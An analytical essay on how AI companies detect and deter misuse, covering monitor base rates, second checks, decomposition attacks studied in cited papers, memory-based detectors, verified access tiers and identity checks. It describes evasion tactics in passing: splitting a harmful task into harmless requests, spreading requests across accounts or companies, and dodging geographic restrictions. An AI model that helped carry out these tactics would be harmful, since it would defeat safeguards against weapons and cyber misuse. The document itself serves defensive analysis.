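Penalties that deter attackers therefore fall mostly on other people. Suppose the company wants each attacker to face an expected penalty of $1,000. The monitor misses one attacker in ten, so a flag has to cost the user about $1,100. If innocent users lose the same amount, the 100 who are flagged for each attacker among the accounts lose about $110,000 in total. That may be acceptable if the attacker could start an epidemic, but not if they want to send spam. If the company reported every flagged account to the police, it would accuse more than 100 innocent people for each attacker.

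A second check can change this greatly. Suppose it confirms as attackers 90 per cent of the flagged attackers and only 1 per cent of the flagged innocent users.

| Checks | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Chance that a flagged account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| With an independent second check | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| With a second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 0.81 | 50 | 1.6% |

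The independent check clears one flagged attacker in ten, but the company can justify a much larger penalty for the rest. The last row shows how much this depends on the check being independent. If one automated monitor flags a malware analyst's code, another may flag it for the same reason. A human who knows where the analyst works is more likely to notice the mistake.

The company could also monitor only a riskier group, such as accounts that ask detailed questions about pathogens. If one account in 1,000 in this group belongs to an attacker, an account flagged by the same monitor has a 47 per cent chance of being an attacker's. But the legitimate users in this group are mostly biologists, whose questions resemble an attacker's, so the monitor may wrongly flag more of them. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, the chance drops to 1.8 per cent.

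Even a close look at an account may not show what its owner intends. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon. They had reportedly got around geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Such evasion is useful evidence because it is partly independent of the biology, but a scientist in a country without access to Claude might do the same for innocent reasons.

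### Requests that are harmless one at a time

Monitoring is harder when no single request looks dangerous. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

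*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game with a fixed number of turns. The user knows whether they are malicious or benign, but the AI system does not. At each turn the user sends a request, and the system answers or refuses. A conversation can be harmful even if every exchange in it is harmless. Unlike Han and Zhu, La Malfa and colleagues also score helpfulness, separately from safety.

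Their first theorem is about a system that sees only the current request. Suppose a request is worth answering in one conversation but would supply the last piece of something harmful in another. The system can't tell the two conversations apart, so it must treat the request the same way in both. An attacker will sometimes succeed unless the system always refuses, which would leave the benign user without help. The system therefore can't guarantee both zero failures and usefulness. Letting it see a fixed number of recent requests doesn't solve the problem in general, because the requests that reveal the attack may have come earlier.

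The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a company can still accept a small risk. If one in 100,000 people who send a request is assembling something harmful, answering is reasonable unless the harm would be more than about 100,000 times the benefit of answering one legitimate user. Most cybercrime is unlikely to do that much harm, but a pathogen that could start an epidemic might well do so.

### What a memory of past requests costs

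La Malfa and colleagues show that a system can sometimes avoid this dilemma by keeping a running record of the conversation, which they call a watchman. This works only if the record distinguishes every conversation history in which another answer could lead to harm from every one in which it couldn't.

A record that tracks m relevant pieces of information has to distinguish up to 2^m combinations. With 20 pieces there are about a million combinations, but the record needs only 20 bits of storage, one for each piece that the user may have obtained.

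Deciding whether a new request completes something harmful can take much more work. If harmful combinations follow no pattern and the company can test only one combination at a time, checking a new request against 20 remembered ones may take about a million tests. But if adding a piece never makes a harmful collection harmless, which seems realistic for most technical knowledge, one test of the whole collection is enough.

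The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes benign users never need an answer that could help an attacker with the same history cause harm. In a year of ordinary work, a virologist might ask for every piece of information that an attacker would want. Her record would then look just like the attacker's, so the company could not tell them apart by their past requests and would need to know something about who she is.

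The risk of a mistake also grows over a long conversation. If the record has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a dangerous point at each turn, La Malfa and colleagues' bound puts the failure rate over 100 turns at no more than 10 per cent. An attacker who discovers a rare kind of mistake can try to trigger it.

La Malfa and colleagues trained defences against attackers that were learning at the same time. On one set of test requests, the defence for the open-weight model Qwen3.6 cut the attack success rate from 15.4 to 7.3 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4 to 6.7 per cent. For Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell only from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent. If nearly all users are innocent, refusing an extra tenth of their requests is a serious drawback for a defence that stops only a few more attacks.

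### How well monitors detect covert misuse

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well a company can detect attackers who spread a task over many requests. They wanted questions that a guarded model would refuse and that an attacker couldn't answer with a weaker model. They had a language model write 4,800 harder and more harmful versions of existing questions about misuse. They kept the 4,042 that several strong models answered the same way, and from those the 1,227 that models with safety training refused. After they removed the questions that weaker models could answer, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

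A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector given one request at a time scored only 0.60 on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests. Training it on examples from the benchmark raised this to 0.76. The same kind of training raised its score on ordinary jailbreaks to 0.89, so the split tasks were harder to detect.

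Brown and colleagues then gave the detector a memory of each user. It kept the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400 and judged them together. This raised the small detector's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised a larger model's from 0.71 to 0.86. A simpler memory that kept the latest requests failed when harmful requests were a small part of the history, much as La Malfa and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better, but false alarms still rose as the share of harmful requests fell.

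A score of 0.86 is far too low when attackers are rare. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmful and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width. If the company sets the detector to flag 0.1 per cent of innocent users, it catches only about 6 per cent of harmful ones. To catch 90 per cent, it has to flag about 40 per cent of innocent users. The detectors used Llama models from 2024. Current detectors may be considerably better, and would have to be to match the monitor in the opening example.

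Brown and colleagues also assume that the company can trace all of a user's requests to one person. An attacker with ten accounts has ten short histories, each of which may look innocent. Identity checks can help the company connect them. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that OpenAI lets one identity document verify only one developer organisation every 90 days, so an attacker who wants ten verified organisations at once needs ten documents. If an attacker splits requests between competing companies, none of them can easily connect those requests.

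### When a check is worth its cost

Companies also have to decide which requests to inspect closely. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) models this decision as a Bayesian game with several stages. Benign and malicious users send requests to local servers, whose owners choose which requests to run through a detector before passing them on to a language model. Checking takes time and computing power, but a malicious request that gets through wastes computing power on the language model.

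After each stage, the server owners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the latest detection results and how closely new requests resemble known attacks. They then estimate how many requests to check by raising the number by one until another check would cost too much.

In a test with 20 users, four of them malicious, this method reduced the delay for benign users by about 16 per cent and the use of graphics-processor memory by nearly 18 per cent, compared with no checking. But with one attacker in 100,000 accounts, rather than one in five, checking would save almost no computing. Because the model counts only delay and computing resources, not the harm that a successful attack might do, the same reasoning could then lead a company to check hardly anything.

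The answer changes when we account for the harm attackers cause. Suppose a human review costs $5 and always recognises an attacker. Reviewing a random account is worthwhile only if stopping an attacker prevents more than $500,000 of harm. If the automated monitor has already flagged the account, this threshold falls to about $560. It therefore makes sense to run cheap classifiers on everything and save human reviewers for flagged accounts.

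### Screening by access tier

Companies can also learn something about users by offering fewer restrictions to those who pass extra checks, an approach economists call screening. It works if getting verified is worthwhile for legitimate users but not for attackers.

Suppose the tier is worth $20,000 to a security firm and $100,000 to an attacker. If the company only checks passports, both apply, because the check takes the firm an hour and a convincing false identity costs the attacker $5,000. If the company also asks for certified staff and evidence of past work, an established firm already has them, but an attacker who would need $150,000 to fake them stays out. The best requirements are therefore ones that legitimate applicants have already met for other reasons. A high price is a poor substitute, because the attacker in this example would pay more than the firm.

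The 2026 programmes for security professionals broadly follow this logic. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, a description of the work and basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing, background checks and stronger account security |
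| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorisation to test critical systems such as power grids, and a review in collaboration with the US government |

A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get into the middle tier if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is similarly divided into tiers. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red, and neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. Blue members face the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as everyone else.

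The two companies' access policies initially differed more. In April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. A short list keeps out more attackers but also most of the people who defend smaller systems. Tiers are a compromise, although a researcher with no employer still can't apply for the least restricted tools.

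For biology, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Screening can also make monitoring of ordinary accounts more accurate. If 80 of the 100 innocent users flagged in the opening example were professionals who moved to a verified tier, monitoring would flag only 20 innocent users for every 0.9 attackers. The chance that a flagged account belonged to an attacker would rise from 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. But an attacker who got into the verified tier would face weaker safeguards than before.

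### Stolen identities, insiders and privacy

An attacker who can't pass the checks may steal the account of someone who has. From September 2026, OpenAI required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The identity check connects the account to a real person, and the passkey makes it much harder for anyone else to use the account. Neither measure helps if that person is malicious or takes a bribe. A state can also place its own people in a genuine security firm.

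If one verified user in 10,000 misuses their access each year, a team of 75 has about a 0.75 per cent chance of containing such a person, and a team of 25 has about a 0.25 per cent chance. Across 100 teams of 75, the chance of at least one such person rises to 53 per cent. Limiting team size therefore reduces the risk within each organisation, but Anthropic still needs to monitor the whole tier, which is why it requires most members to let it retain their data. It also asks organisations in the two higher tiers to confirm that they carry out background checks, but it relies on them to answer truthfully.

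These checks take some privacy from honest users, and much less from attackers who use false identities. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) explains that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents, and that Anthropic can look at them in cases such as appeals. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* reports that some users called this a "dealbreaker" and said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

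Identity checks also burden some honest users more than others. A journalist who works under a pseudonym may have good reasons not to send anyone a passport. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for government services, describes a blind participant who used AI to make sure he had photographed his ID correctly. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital IDs, so people who can't easily photograph a physical document may find its check harder than a well-equipped attacker does.

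### What hidden rules cost honest users

Legitimate users who don't know what triggers a safeguard can't take care to avoid it. According to The News International's *Claude now wants your passport*, Anthropic had not said which features would trigger an identity check. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI restricts accounts it predicts belong to minors without telling the owners, who have to verify their identity to remove the restriction. An adult whose account is restricted by mistake may not know there is a restriction to appeal.

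Whether it is worth keeping the threshold for blocking accounts secret depends on how much harm secrecy prevents. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. If it publishes the threshold, it catches 80 attackers and wrongly blocks 5,000 innocent users. If it hides the threshold, it catches 90 attackers but wrongly blocks 10,000 innocent users, because those users no longer know what to avoid. For each extra attacker caught, it wrongly blocks 500 more innocent users. If each wrongful block costs the user $200, secrecy is worthwhile only if catching an extra attacker prevents more than $100,000 of harm. Secrecy would be easy to justify against attackers seeking help with a biological weapon, but not against most petty fraud.

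Companies can also reduce the unfairness while keeping most of the benefit of secrecy. They can tell a user that their account is restricted, what kind of activity was responsible and how to appeal, without revealing the exact threshold. This notice gives an attacker some information, so a company may reasonably delay it during an investigation, but an honest user needs it to get a mistake corrected.

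An appeal can serve as the second check. When Anthropic updated its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson said the new identity checks were for a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Honest users can regain full access by completing the check, while attackers may not want to identify themselves.

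But refusing to show identification is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose nine in ten of the flagged attackers in the opening example refuse, compared with three in ten of the flagged innocent users. For each 100,000 accounts, about 30 innocent users and 0.8 attackers refuse. If a company banned everyone who refused, about 97 per cent of those banned would be innocent.
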